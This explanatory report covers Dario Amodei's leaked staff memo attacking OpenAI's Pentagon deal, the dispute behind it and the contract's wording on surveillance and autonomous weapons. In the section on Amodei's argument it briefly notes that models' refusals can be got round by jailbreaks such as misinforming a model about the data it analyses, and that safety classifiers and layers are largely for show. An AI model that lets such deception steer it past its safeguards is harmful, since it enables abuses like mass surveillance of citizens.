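# Dario Amodei's leaked staff memo on OpenAI's Pentagon deal and the White House

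## What had happened when Amodei wrote the memo?

On 27 February 2026 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, posted a memo of about 1,600 words to his staff. That afternoon the US government had cut Anthropic off, and that night its biggest rival, OpenAI, announced it would supply AI models to the Pentagon for classified work. In the memo Amodei attacked OpenAI's account of its deal and gave his own view of why the Trump administration disliked Anthropic. The Information, a technology news site, published the memo on 4 March, and he apologised for its tone the next day. The quarrel behind the memo had been going on for months.

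Amodei worked at OpenAI with Sam Altman, its chief executive, before leaving to start Anthropic. He founded it in 2021 with six other former OpenAI employees, according to Anthropic's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026), which opened its later lawsuit against the government. Greg Brockman, whom the memo also mentions, is OpenAI's president and one of its founders. Pete Hegseth heads the Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War. Emil Michael, his under secretary for research and engineering and a former Uber executive, ran the department's negotiations with Anthropic. Michael, Amodei and Altman had known one another for years through Silicon Valley business and had often not got along, according to Frenkel, Metz and Barnes's *How talks between anthropic and the Defense Dept. fell apart*, a New York Times reconstruction based on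 interviews with a dozen people.

### Anthropic's work for the Pentagon

Anthropic's main product is Claude, a large language model. This is a program that learns from huge amounts of text to answer questions, write code and, with the right tools, carry out tasks by itself. Claude reached the military through Palantir, a data analytics company approved for classified operations. Defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude through Palantir in November 2024, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2026). Anthropic's *Statement on the comments from Secretary of War Pete Hegseth* (2026) dates the start of its support for the military to June 2024.

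The contract that the press kept mentioning was separate and came later. In July 2025 the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office gave Anthropic a two-year agreement, worth up to $200 million, to work out where its models could help and eventually design a prototype. Google, OpenAI and xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, got similar agreements with the same ceiling. The Palantir route set Anthropic apart. Metz (2026) explains in *A Guide to the Pentagon's Dance With Anthropic and OpenAI* that it put Claude on classified systems before the other three companies' models and spread it widely inside the department. That made Claude awkward to replace. During the dispute, one official told reporters that "we need them and we need them now", which Anthropic later quoted in its *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief*.

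Anthropic's customers accept a usage policy that restricts what they may do with Claude. For the military, the company built dedicated versions of the model, called Claude Gov, and wrote a looser policy that allowed, among other things, offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence. But the policy always barred mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). These limits were purely contractual. Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing them and could not directly see what the Pentagon did with the model, which partly explains why it later fought so hard over wording. For a long time the Pentagon did not seem to mind the restrictions. While they were in force, one of its security agencies vetted Anthropic for 18 months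 and then gave it a Top Secret facility clearance.

### The red lines and "all lawful purposes"

The dispute began in autumn 2025, when Anthropic and the Pentagon discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's AI platform. The department asked Anthropic to drop its usage policy and let the military use Claude for "all lawful uses" (officials also said "all lawful purposes" and "any lawful use"). Such a clause lets the military do anything with a model that the law allows, without further restrictions from the supplier. By the end of the year, the department had extended the demand to every deployment of Claude. On 9 January 2026, Hegseth ordered his procurement staff to write the phrase into any contract for AI services within 180 days. That month he also criticised AI models that "won't allow you to fight wars". *Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth jabs Anthropic over safety policies*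 (Albergotti, 2026) reports, citing a person familiar with his thinking, that he meant Anthropic.

Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept two, which became known as its red lines. Amodei gave the reasons for each in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026).

On mass domestic surveillance, Amodei worried mainly about data that agencies can buy. He wrote that current law lets the government purchase detailed records of Americans' movements, web browsing and associations without a warrant. Each record reveals little by itself, but a powerful model could combine them into a picture of any person's life, automatically and on a massive scale. A promise to obey the law would not prevent this, because the purchases are already legal. Amodei complained that the law had not caught up with the technology. He did not object to lawful foreign intelligence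 work.

Amodei was less absolute about fully autonomous weapons, which select and engage targets with no human involved, than the phrase "red line" suggests. He thought they might one day be critical to national defence. But he wrote that today's models were not reliable enough to run them, and the department had not accepted his offer of joint research to make the models reliable enough.

Defence officials replied that they had no intention of doing either thing. Michael told CBS News that federal law and Pentagon policy already barred both, and that at some point "you have to trust your military to do the right thing." The officials objected to a private company making the decision. The objection had some merit. Jerry McGinn of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, said in *OpenAI says it shares Anthropic's 'red lines' over military AI use* (Bond and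 Brumfiel, 2026) that contractors don't usually get to dictate how the department uses their products, since it would then have to negotiate use cases in every contract. Still, if the department really had no wish to do either thing, it is hard to see how two narrow exceptions would have hurt it, except by setting a precedent.

A military operation made matters worse. US forces captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, on 3 January, and on 15 February The Wall Street Journal reported that Anthropic had raised concerns with Palantir about its technology's role in the capture. Pentagon officials took this as proof that the company would interfere in operations. It is unclear what Anthropic's staff said. *Secretary of War Tweets That Anthropic is Now a Supply Chain Risk*, by the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, reports flat denials that anything of the kind happened, but also a source who insisted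 that the conversation was real and had set off the whole dispute. In the later court case, Michael described what appears to be the same episode, a remark by an unnamed Anthropic executive to a software vendor. Nobody in that case disputed that Amodei had told the department, before the government acted, that he had no objection to the use in question.

### What a supply-chain risk designation is

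By mid-February officials were talking about more than ending a contract. They were close, one told reporters, to designating Anthropic a "supply chain risk".

Congress created this power after concluding in 2010 that a globalised technology industry had left military systems open to attack. The statute defines the risk as one that "an adversary may sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, or otherwise subvert" a national security system to spy on it or degrade it. A foreign manufacturer that hides a back door in a router would be a clear example. Once the defence secretary designates a supplier, he can exclude it from those systems as a contractor or subcontractor. He must first consult procurement officials, find in writing that the exclusion is necessary and that no less intrusive measure will do, and notify Congress. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California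 read the statute as giving him no authority to stop other agencies from buying the supplier's products or to make every defence contractor stop working with it.

The government had never applied the label to a domestic company. Nolan (2026), in *The Pentagon brands Anthropic CEO a 'liar' with a 'God complex'*, names China's Huawei and the Russian cybersecurity firm Kaspersky as the kind of company that normally receives it. The label was also an odd fit because the statute is about covert sabotage, whereas Anthropic had stated its conditions openly and was negotiating over them. Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, told Metz that if the department disliked Anthropic's terms, it should have chosen to "cancel the contract and walk away."

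### The last four days

On Tuesday 24 February Hegseth met Amodei at the Pentagon for less than an hour. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but said that the department had many other vendors who had never raised them. He then threatened to designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk unless it accepted "all lawful uses" by Friday afternoon. The court papers put the deadline at 5:00 p.m., but OPB's *Anthropic refuses to bend to Pentagon on AI safeguards* (2026) reported that the Pentagon's spokesman, Sean Parnell, publicly set it at 5:01. Hegseth also raised the alternative of using the Defense Production Act, a Korean War-era law, to compel Anthropic to supply Claude without restrictions. Amodei pointed out that the two threats contradicted each other, since one treated Anthropic as a danger to national security and the other treated Claude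 as essential to it.

The next day Altman and Michael discussed a deal for OpenAI on a call. The two had a rough framework within a day, according to Frenkel and colleagues. OpenAI would accept "all lawful purposes" and keep the right to put its own technical guardrails on its models. Altman also urged the Pentagon not to give Anthropic the supply-chain label.

Anthropic turned down the Pentagon's "best and final" offer on Thursday 26 February. A spokesperson told Nolan that the new contract language had made "virtually no progress" and came with legalese that would let the department set the safeguards aside at will. Amodei said in a public statement that the company could not "in good conscience accede" to the demand, but would help with a smooth handover if the department chose another supplier. That evening Michael called him a liar with a "God-complex" on X and accused him of wanting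 to control the US military personally. The tone in private was apparently friendlier. Anthropic's head of policy, Sarah Heck, later swore that the negotiations stayed "cordial and amicable" through 27 February, and Michael did not dispute this in his own declarations.

Also on Thursday evening, Altman wrote to OpenAI's staff that his company had the same red lines as Anthropic: no AI for mass surveillance or autonomous lethal weapons, and humans in the loop for high-stakes automated decisions. The memo, which Axios' *Sam Altman says OpenAI shares Anthropic's red lines in Pentagon fight* (2026) quotes at length, also said he wanted to see whether OpenAI could reach its own agreement for classified work, covering any use except those "unlawful or unsuited to cloud deployments". On Friday morning he repeated on CNBC that the companies shared red lines, and added that he mostly trusted Anthropic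 and thought it really cared about safety. More than 330 employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind had by then signed an open letter backing Anthropic's position. If the New York Times chronology is right, the framework between OpenAI and the Pentagon already existed when Altman went on television.

At 3:47 p.m. Eastern time on Friday, more than an hour before the deadline, Donald Trump announced on Truth Social that he was directing every federal agency to "IMMEDIATELY CEASE" using Anthropic's technology. The Department of War and other agencies that relied on it would have six months to phase it out. Trump called Anthropic a "radical left, woke company". He had told Hegseth that morning that the post was ready.

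Michael was on a call with Anthropic's executives at the time, and the two sides kept talking. By then they were arguing about a few words on surveillance. The Pentagon wanted Anthropic to allow the collection and analysis of unclassified commercial bulk data on Americans, such as phone locations and browsing records. Anthropic was willing to let the National Security Agency use Claude on classified material gathered under the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, but wanted a legally binding promise that the department would not use Claude on the commercial data at all. People on both sides told the Times that they had been close. Perhaps they were, but the missing words mattered, because Amodei had described this same purchased data the day before when he explained the surveillance red line.

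Michael then asked to speak to Amodei, but learned that he was conferring with his executives and wanted more time. Frenkel and colleagues place this minutes before the deadline. Thezvi, working partly from Michael's posts, puts the calls at 5:01 and 5:02, after the deadline had passed.

At 5:14 p.m. Hegseth posted on X, accusing Anthropic of "arrogance and betrayal" and of trying to seize a veto over military operations. He said that he was directing his department to designate the company a supply-chain risk and that, effective immediately, no contractor, supplier or partner of the US military could conduct "any commercial activity" with it. Taken literally, this would have covered Amazon and Google, defence contractors that are also two of Anthropic's biggest investors. Anthropic replied at 8:25 p.m. that it had heard nothing directly from the department or the White House about the state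 of the talks, that its position would not change, and that it would challenge any designation in court. The formal letter of designation did not arrive until March.

At an OpenAI company meeting that afternoon, just after Trump's post, Altman told employees that an agreement with the Pentagon was emerging. According to Goldman's *OpenAI strikes a deal with the Pentagon* (2026), he said the government would let OpenAI build its own "safety stack", a set of technical, policy and human controls around the model, and would not force the model to do a task it refused. Thezvi puts the public announcement at 9:56 p.m., but the Times reports that Altman was still settling details with Michael by phone at 10, so the exact time is uncertain. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Reaches Agreement With Pentagon to Deploy AI Models* (2026) reported the deal by 10:12.

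Altman wrote on X that two of OpenAI's most important principles were a ban on domestic mass surveillance and human responsibility for the use of force. He said the department agreed with both and "we put them into our agreement." He asked the Pentagon to offer the same terms to every AI company. Yet OpenAI had also accepted "all lawful purposes", the phrase Anthropic had spent months refusing. Either the Pentagon had granted OpenAI in three days what it would not grant Anthropic, or the two companies were asking for different protections. Amodei was sure they were asking for different protections, and by his own account he wrote to his staff the same day.

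## What does the memo say, and how do we know?

The press calls it a memo, but Amodei wrote it as a post on Slack, a workplace chat app. It apparently went to all of Anthropic's employees, according to Goldman (2026), in *The Anthropic–OpenAI feud and their Pentagon dispute expose a deeper problem*. The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO attacks OpenAI's Pentagon deal as "safety theater"* puts their number at more than 2,000. The post was 1,600 words, which is very long for a chat message, but Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI #158*, still thinks that calling it a memo is a stretch. His objection is fair, because "memo" suggests something that lawyers and press officers have reviewed, and this reads as if Amodei wrote it quickly and in anger.

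The Information broke the story on Wednesday 4 March and printed the whole text for its subscribers. Most other outlets worked from that copy, so nearly everything public goes back to a single leak. The next day Amodei (2026), in *Where things stand with the Department of War*, acknowledged "a post internal to the company", apologised for its tone and called it out of date. He did not claim that The Information had altered or omitted anything, which makes its copy more trustworthy. He denied that Anthropic had leaked the post or asked anyone else to.

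Leaks like this from Anthropic were rare. Amodei often writes long messages to his staff, but Heath (2026), in *Dario's big leak*, could find only one that had leaked before, a July 2025 note about courting investors in the Middle East. Mowshowitz also says Anthropic's memos have mostly stayed inside the company, and he thinks this is why Amodei could be so frank in them. His frankness goes back to Anthropic's early days as a small research group, when, according to Albergotti (2026) in *Anthropic’s Amodei grows up on the job*, he played the "wise professor", thinking aloud on Slack and trusting his colleagues to keep it to themselves.

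With one known leak in almost five years, Amodei had some reason to expect the memo to stay private, though posting it to 2,000 people in the middle of a fight with the government was riskier than usual. Albergotti writes that it "would no doubt leak", but that is easier to say in hindsight. Amodei's private remarks have also reached reporters in other ways. The Currency's *The decadelong feud shaping the future of AI* reports that he told colleagues the court battle between Altman and Elon Musk was like the fight between Hitler and Stalin, and likened OpenAI and other rivals to tobacco companies. So the memo does not seem to have been the only time he was harsh about OpenAI.

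### When did Amodei write it?

Amodei says he wrote the post within a few hours of Trump's order, Hegseth's announcement and OpenAI's deal. On 5 March he called it six days old, which dates it to Friday 27 February. The Information also reports that he sent it that Friday.

One passage reads as if it was written slightly after that date. Near the end of the memo, Amodei told his staff that people mostly saw OpenAI's deal as "sketchy or suspicious" and saw Anthropic as "the heroes (we're #2 in the App Store now!)". Slashdot's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei Calls OpenAI's Messaging Around Military Deal 'Straight Up Lies'* reposted the TechCrunch report that contains the full sentence. OpenAI had announced its deal only at about 10 p.m. Eastern time that Friday, which seems to leave too little time for the public to form an opinion and for Claude to climb the download chart before the day ended.

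Amodei probably had time to write the memo on Friday. Anthropic is based in San Francisco, where it was about 7 p.m. when the deal came out, so he had around five hours left that day. Claude's climb could have started before the deal, since Anthropic's refusal had been in the news since Thursday and Trump's post had been up since lunchtime in California. People on Twitter could also have decided that the deal was sketchy before the evening was over.

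There is also some evidence against a much later date. On Monday 2 March OpenAI added stronger language to its contract, and Altman conceded that the deal had "looked opportunistic and sloppy", as The Decoder reports. None of the published quotations from the memo mentions either event, though Amodei would very likely have used them in a post about OpenAI's bad faith. Claude also later reached No. 1 in the App Store, so his boast that it was No. 2 suggests he wrote the memo while it was still climbing.

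None of the reports gives the hour at which Claude reached second place, so the ranking alone can't establish when Amodei wrote the post. Late on Friday fits everything else, and The Information, which had obtained the text, gives the same day, though he may have finished after midnight. The date matters mainly because it means his complaints about OpenAI's contract concern the original version, before Monday's changes.

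### The argument

Mowshowitz, who went through the memo point by point, thinks Amodei wanted to give his employees points to use in arguments on Twitter and elsewhere. If so, he meant for them to repeat those points publicly but keep the memo itself private.

He started with OpenAI's public messaging about the deal, which he called "mendacious" and "an example of who they really are".

OpenAI had accepted "all lawful purposes" and was relying on what it called a "safety layer" to prevent abuses. TechRadar's *'Straight up lies'* quotes Amodei as saying that approaches of this kind "mostly do not work". He wrote that his company's "general sense" was that in military applications they were "maybe 20% real and 80% safety theater".

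His main reason was that a model lacks the facts that make a task acceptable or unacceptable. It has no information about whether a human is in the loop, whether the people in a dataset it analyses are Americans, or whether customers handed the data over with consent or someone bought it "in sketchier ways". A model's trained refusals of certain requests are also unreliable. Users can get round them with tricks known as jailbreaks. Amodei wrote that a jailbreak often takes no more than "misinforming the model about the data it is analyzing".

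Amodei was equally critical of the other parts of a safety layer. Palantir had offered a classifier, a separate program that would supposedly block certain uses. Amodei took the offer to mean that Palantir had misread the problem and thought Anthropic just needed to placate "some unhappy employees." Another safeguard is to station company engineers with the military customer. According to Mowshowitz, Amodei replied that Anthropic already did this and that the engineers could check only a small fraction of the queries.

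Amodei wrote that the main reason OpenAI had accepted the deal and Anthropic had not was that "they cared about placating employees, and we actually cared about preventing abuses". He also denied that the Pentagon had offered Anthropic the same terms. He wrote that Anthropic had asked for some of the terms OpenAI got and the Pentagon had refused.

The memo then turned to the contract and the two red lines. On surveillance, Amodei argued that the department has legal authority to conduct some domestic surveillance, so a promise to stay within the law would not rule it out. In his account of the quarrel over commercial data, the Pentagon offered near the end of the talks to accept Anthropic's terms if the company deleted one phrase about the "analysis of bulk acquired data". He wrote that this line "exactly matched this scenario we were most worried about" and added, "We found that very suspicious."

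On weapons, he pointed out that the rule requiring a human in the loop is a Pentagon policy from the Biden years. Hegseth could change it by himself, so Amodei did not count it as "a real constraint".

Amodei then accused Altman of falsely "presenting himself as a peacemaker and dealmaker". Altman publicly backed Anthropic's red lines while he had signed a contract that, in Amodei's view, undermined them. Amodei thought this was deliberate, and that by "undercutting our public support" Altman was making it easier for the administration to punish Anthropic.

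The passage that caused most of the trouble gave what Amodei called "the real reasons" why the Pentagon and the Trump administration "do not like us". Tangermann, in *Dario Amodei Says Trump Is Mad*, has the most complete wording of the later items, and The Decoder supplies the rest. There were five reasons:

- Anthropic had not donated to Trump, "while OpenAI/Greg have donated a lot" (Greg is Brockman).
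- It had not given "dictator-style praise to Trump (while Sam has)".
- It had supported AI regulation, which went against the administration's agenda.
- It had told the truth about AI policy issues such as job displacement.
- It had kept to its red lines "with integrity", where others, he implied, had worked with the administration on safeguards that were mostly a show for their own staff.

This was a small part of the memo. Mowshowitz says most of the text was about Altman, OpenAI and why its safety plan would fail. He thinks the leak would have done far less damage without this one paragraph.

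Amodei ended with public opinion. He wrote that the "attempted spin/gaslighting" was not working very well on the public or the media, and here he mentioned the heroes and the App Store. "It is working on some Twitter morons, which doesn't matter", he added. His main worry was how to stop it from working on OpenAI's employees. "Due to selection effects, they're sort of a gullible bunch", he wrote, but it still seemed important to him to push back on the narratives that Altman was "peddling" to them.

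He presumably used "selection effects" to mean that people who distrusted Altman had tended to leave OpenAI or never join, so those who stayed were more inclined to believe him. His interest in OpenAI's staff fits the rest of his argument. If OpenAI had signed a weak deal and made it sound stronger to keep its employees happy, employees who realised this could cause the company real trouble. But the remark was an odd way to talk about potential allies. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic CEO apologizes for leaked memo calling OpenAI staff ‘gullible’*, reports that critics of the memo, several of whom had sympathised with Anthropic until then, pointed out that many OpenAI employees had signed open letters supporting Anthropic's stance.

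### What Amodei did not write

The memo's full text was behind a paywall, so most people read only excerpts or summaries. Some of the summaries were rather imprecise.

The most inflammatory paraphrase of the memo came from Albergotti, who wrote that Amodei was "calling Trump a petty dictator". The phrase "petty dictator" is Albergotti's. The Information quotes Amodei as writing, "We haven't given dictator-style praise to Trump (while Sam has)." That sentence suggests that Trump enjoys the kind of flattery dictators get, but it is aimed at Altman at least as much as at the president.

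Reports also tended to give fewer than the five reasons. Sherwood News' *Amodei told staff that Anthropic was targeted for lack of “dictator-style praise”* reduced them to more or less one. It also said Amodei had noted that Brockman and his wife gave $25 million to a pro-Trump political committee. In the quoted text, he wrote only that they had donated "a lot", and The Decoder and Tangermann give the sum as their own background.

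"Targeted" also goes a bit further than the memo. Amodei listed reasons the administration disliked Anthropic. He clearly thought the dislike and the punishment were connected, but his list doesn't establish that one caused the other. Even The Information's newsletter about its own scoop made the same inference, writing that Amodei had explained the Pentagon's "targeting" of Anthropic partly by the missing praise.

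A few smaller changes are worth knowing about:

- **"Straight up lies."** Reporters quoted these three words without the rest of the sentence and disagreed about their object. TechCrunch applied them to OpenAI's messaging, Goldman to many of Altman's comments and Nolan to Altman's public statements. It makes some difference whether Amodei was attacking a company's publicity or calling one man a liar, and the fragment alone can't settle it.
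- **"80% safety theater."** The Decoder's introduction has Amodei attacking OpenAI's contract in these words. His own sentence had a "maybe" in it, and it was about a type of safeguard in military use. He was not grading the contract as a whole.
- **"Twitter morons."** Nolan takes this to mean OpenAI's supporters. Amodei's target was a little narrower, namely the people on Twitter who were falling for what he regarded as spin.

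Another phrase, "threat to safety", sometimes circulates as a quotation from the memo. It does not appear in any of the passages quoted by The Decoder, TechCrunch, Tangermann, Goldman, Nolan or TechRadar, and Mowshowitz does not mention it in his long commentary. The closest quoted phrase is "safety theater", which means something different, since a safeguard can be mostly for show without threatening anybody. "Threat to safety" is most likely a summariser's phrase that someone later put in quotation marks, and it shouldn't be attributed to Amodei unless a passage from the full text supports it.

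Some pages that look machine-written are worse. Editor J, in *Anthropic CEO's Leaked Internal Memo*, claims that Amodei described OpenAI's pursuit of Pentagon contracts as "dictator-style praise". The quotation is real, but he was describing something else, and the claim makes little sense. Biotop's *The Cost of an Unsent Draft* says he excused the memo as an "early draft" and a "misunderstanding of tone". Neither phrase is in his apology, and despite the article's title, the memo had been sent to more than 2,000 people.

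## Does the wording of OpenAI's contract rule out the uses Amodei feared?

The version of the contract that Amodei was attacking mostly didn't rule out the uses he feared. It let the Pentagon use OpenAI's models for anything that the law and the Pentagon's own policies allowed, which included much of what worried him. An amendment three days later strengthened the surveillance terms, though how much depends on how government lawyers read a few ordinary-looking words.

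Neither side has published the whole contract. The main source is OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), a web page dated 28 February that reproduces two paragraphs of it. OpenAI presumably picked paragraphs that helped its case. If Amodei wrote his memo on the Friday night, as he says, even these were not yet public, and he guessed the wording rather well from Altman's announcement and the Pentagon's offers to Anthropic.

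### The clauses OpenAI published

The first sentence permits the Pentagon to use the system for "all lawful purposes", provided that use is consistent with applicable law, "operational requirements" and "well-established safety and oversight protocols". These conditions restrict very little. Howard and Versweyveld (2026) note in *Can a Contract Freeze the Law on Autonomous Weapons?* that "applicable law" only repeats "lawful", and that operational requirements are whatever the department's operations require. They write that no such protocols exist yet for this technology, and it would be hard to argue that the military couldn't set its own.

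The next sentence of the contract bars the Pentagon from using the system to "independently direct autonomous weapons", but only "where law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control". If no existing rule requires human control of a particular weapon, the sentence does not stop OpenAI's model from directing it. The model is also barred from taking over other "high-stakes decisions", but only if law, regulation, or policy already reserves them for a person.

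A third sentence cites Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomy in weapons, and gives its date, 25 January 2023. It cites the directive for the rule that AI in autonomous and semi-autonomous systems must undergo rigorous testing before deployment.

The second paragraph covers intelligence work. Any handling of private information must comply with the Fourth Amendment, two surveillance and intelligence statutes, the presidential order that governs the intelligence agencies, and department directives "requiring a defined foreign intelligence purpose". The Pentagon may not use the system for "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' private information "as consistent with these authorities". The grammar is odd, but the last phrase seems to mean that the listed authorities determine what counts as unconstrained. If so, monitoring under even a loose constraint would be allowed. "Private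 information" is also open to interpretation, since a government lawyer could argue that data sold by brokers isn't private. The paragraph also bars use for domestic law enforcement, except where the Posse Comitatus Act, which limits the military's role in policing, and other laws permit it.

So each restriction refers to rules the government already has to follow. In a post that Howard and Versweyveld quote, Minnesota law professor Alan Rozenshtein concluded from the published language that the terms were probably "not substantive restrictions on what DoD could do".

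### Does Pentagon policy require a human in the loop?

Amodei was right that Hegseth could change the human-in-the-loop policy by himself, which Amodei dated to the Biden years. But the policy is weaker than Amodei suggested, because it contains no general rule that a person must approve each use of force.

The policy predates the Biden administration. Ashton Carter, then deputy defence secretary, issued the first version in November 2012, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026), and the department last revised it in January 2023. The current text, the Department of Defense's *DoD Directive 3000.09 Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), requires designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It defines an autonomous weapon as one that, after activation, can select and engage targets without further intervention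 by an operator. It doesn't ban such weapons, and most of it covers how to test them and get them approved.

Three senior officials must approve an autonomous weapon before formal development, and three must approve it again before the military fields it. The under secretary for research and engineering, now Emil Michael, is one of the three at the development stage. The reviewers check, among other things, that the weapon will stay within the time and area its commander intended, that it accounts for risks to people who aren't targets, and that lawyers have reviewed it.

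Some weapons don't need this review, such as a ship's defence system that shoots down incoming missiles by itself while an operator watches and can stop it. The deputy secretary can also waive the review in cases of "urgent military need".

Suppose the Pentagon wanted a drone that finds and attacks people by itself, with OpenAI's model choosing the targets. Under the 2023 directive it would need two rounds of approval and a great deal of testing. It would not clearly need a person to approve each strike. OpenAI's contract keeps the model out only where some rule "requires human control", and a government lawyer would have a decent argument that no rule does here. (OpenAI says that its technical setup would prevent this use anyway, which is a separate claim from what the contract forbids.)

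The best reply to that lawyer is that "appropriate" human judgement over killing people must include approving the strike. But the directive does not define "appropriate". The US government has called it "a flexible term" whose meaning can vary between weapons and even between functions of one weapon. *All Lawful Use*, an Astral Codex Ten guest post by anonymous readers who consulted an expert in national security law, points this out and adds that the institution deciding what is appropriate also wants to use the weapon.

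### Did the contract freeze the 2023 policy?

In response to the worry that Hegseth might rewrite the directive, OpenAI said that the contract refers to the relevant laws and policies "as they exist today", so the Pentagon would have to keep to the current standards even if the rules changed. Katrina Mulligan, who heads OpenAI's national security partnerships, said the company had intended "applicable law" to mean the law at the time of signing.

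The published text offers little support for this. Its only date is in the sentence about testing, and the sentence about human control refers to "Department policy" without a date. So even if the citation locked in the 2023 directive, it would lock in only a duty to test weapons, and the Pentagon could still decide which ones need a human in control.

Howard and Versweyveld doubt that the sentence freezes even the testing duty. They read it as describing the directive without making it part of the contract. They write that parties who want to lock in today's law normally use an explicit "freezing clause", which the published text lacks. In *A Tale of Three Contracts*, Zvi Mowshowitz can see a case that the dated citation fixes the 2023 version, but he thinks the directive is "little practical barrier" either way.

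Howard and Versweyveld also rely on Supreme Court decisions, but this part of their argument is weaker than it looks. In *Louisville & Nashville Railroad v. Mottley* (1911), a couple lost the free lifetime train passes they had accepted as settlement for injuries, because Congress had since banned free passes. In *United States v. Winstar* (1996), Congress took away favourable accounting rules that regulators had promised to savings institutions. These cases show that a contract cannot stop Congress from changing the law. But Amodei feared that the rules would get looser, and these cases do not prevent the Pentagon from promising to follow a stricter standard than the law requires. In *Winstar*, the Court also held the government liable for breaking its promises.

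The wording OpenAI chose is enough on its own to show that the contract does not rule out the uses Amodei feared. Charlie Bullock, a researcher at the think tank LawAI, wrote that the Pentagon was bound only to obey the law and follow its own policy, and that the department "can, of course, change its own policies whenever it wants".

On 5 June, fourteen weeks after the memo, Trump signed an order on AI in national security, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). It gave Hegseth 90 days to update Directive 3000.09 and told him to review it every year after that. The update had to fit the order's general policy of speeding up AI adoption and removing "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment".

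A week later the Democratic senator Ruben Gallego wrote to Hegseth to object to a rushed revision. Gallego (2026) asked what the department would do to limit the risks if the new version sped up fielding, shortened testing or restricted commanders' and operators' ability to exercise human judgement. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* reported that the deadline fell in early September. It is unclear whether Hegseth met it.

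Updating the directive doesn't necessarily loosen its rules. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* argued for using the revision, then pending, to tighten the directive's definitions. But the president was able to order the rewrite with a signature, without Congress. Amodei had made roughly this point about the rule OpenAI was relying on.

### Data the government can buy

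Amodei was largely right that the law already lets agencies buy and analyse revealing records about Americans.

The Fourth Amendment protects Americans against unreasonable searches, and the government usually needs a warrant to search someone's home or tap a phone. In the 1970s the Supreme Court held that this protection mostly does not cover information people give to a company, such as bank records or the numbers they dial. *Carpenter v. United States* (2018) made an exception. Investigators had obtained 127 days of location records for a robbery suspect's phone from his carriers, using a court order that was easier to get than a warrant. The Court ruled five to four that this was a search and that the government generally needs a warrant for such records. The majority called its decision narrow and said it was not considering collection for foreign affairs or national security.

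In *Carpenter*, the government had compelled phone companies to hand over records rather than buying them. The Defense Intelligence Agency, which is part of the Pentagon, relies on this difference. In a January 2021 memo to Senator Ron Wyden, it said it did not read *Carpenter* as requiring a warrant to buy or use commercially available data for intelligence purposes. It was buying phone location data at the time. It kept the U.S. data separate, required special permission to search it, and had given that permission five times in two and a half years.

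You can dispute the agency's reading, since it is strange to require a warrant to demand a person's movements from a phone company but not to buy them from a data broker. But *Carpenter* did not settle whether buying them requires a warrant, and an agency that believes a purchase is lawful will treat it as a lawful purpose under the contract.

Five searches in two and a half years is hardly mass surveillance, and one reason for such restraint is the cost of human labor. Nobody can read every text message a population sends in a month to find the ones about a certain dissident. A computer can search for the dissident's name, but the senders can avoid using it. Astral Codex Ten argues that AI removes this obstacle, because a model could read the whole database for meaning and find patterns in it. The guest authors give the example of a "presumed loyalty" score for every citizen. As far as they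 could tell, nothing in OpenAI's original contract prevented that.

The contract came closest to ruling out the uses Amodei feared by referring to directives that require a foreign intelligence purpose. That requirement would probably stop an agency from scoring citizens as an end in itself. It would be less likely to stop an agency that said it was looking for people with foreign contacts. The department can also rewrite its directives.

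OpenAI replied that the Pentagon considered mass domestic surveillance illegal and had no plans for it, so "all lawful purposes" already excluded it. But "mass domestic surveillance" has no standard definition in American law. According to Astral Codex Ten, the government uses the term only for running mass queries on the communications it intercepts, which it says it doesn't do. Amodei also used the term for analysing bought data, so the Pentagon could sincerely promise never to conduct mass domestic surveillance and still do what he feared.

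### The phrase the Pentagon wanted removed

This difference in meaning helps explain why the talks with Anthropic came down to one phrase, "analysis of bulk acquired data", which Amodei said the Pentagon wanted deleted.

Zvi Mowshowitz gives a similar but more detailed account, based on public and private sources. He says the two sides had agreed on most of the contract and had probably found acceptable wording on autonomous weapons. Another obstacle was the phrase "as appropriate". Michael had described a clause in which the department would keep the ability to override or disable the AI system "as appropriate". Anthropic's lawyers saw the phrase as a loophole, because the department could drop the override by deciding it was inappropriate, for example if an enemy might exploit it. Near the end of the negotiations, the Pentagon was willing to remove most uses of the phrase, but it would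 not give up analyzing large amounts of third-party and public data on Americans.

People on both sides described the same sticking point to The New York Times, so the dispute over this data was very likely real. The exact offer is less certain, because nobody has published the draft clause and Mowshowitz warns that his private sources could be mistaken or lying.

The Pentagon said publicly that the law already barred mass surveillance, but that doesn't explain why it cared so much about one phrase. The reason may have been innocent, since commercial datasets often mix Americans with foreigners, and a flat ban on analysing them might have hindered ordinary foreign intelligence work. Amodei's suspicion was reasonable, but the deletion shows only that the Pentagon wanted to keep the option open, not that anyone planned to use it.

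### The amendment of 2 March

On Monday 2 March, after a weekend of criticism, OpenAI announced that it and the Pentagon had added two sentences to the contract. Under the first, consistent with applicable laws, the Pentagon may not "intentionally" use the system for domestic surveillance of Americans. In the second, the department "understands" this to prohibit "deliberate tracking, surveillance, or monitoring" of them, including "the procurement or use of commercially acquired personal or identifiable information".

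OpenAI also said the department had affirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency, would not use the company's services without a new agreement. This could matter as much as the new sentences, because it would presumably keep the Defense Intelligence Agency from using the models too. But OpenAI didn't quote any contract language for this assurance.

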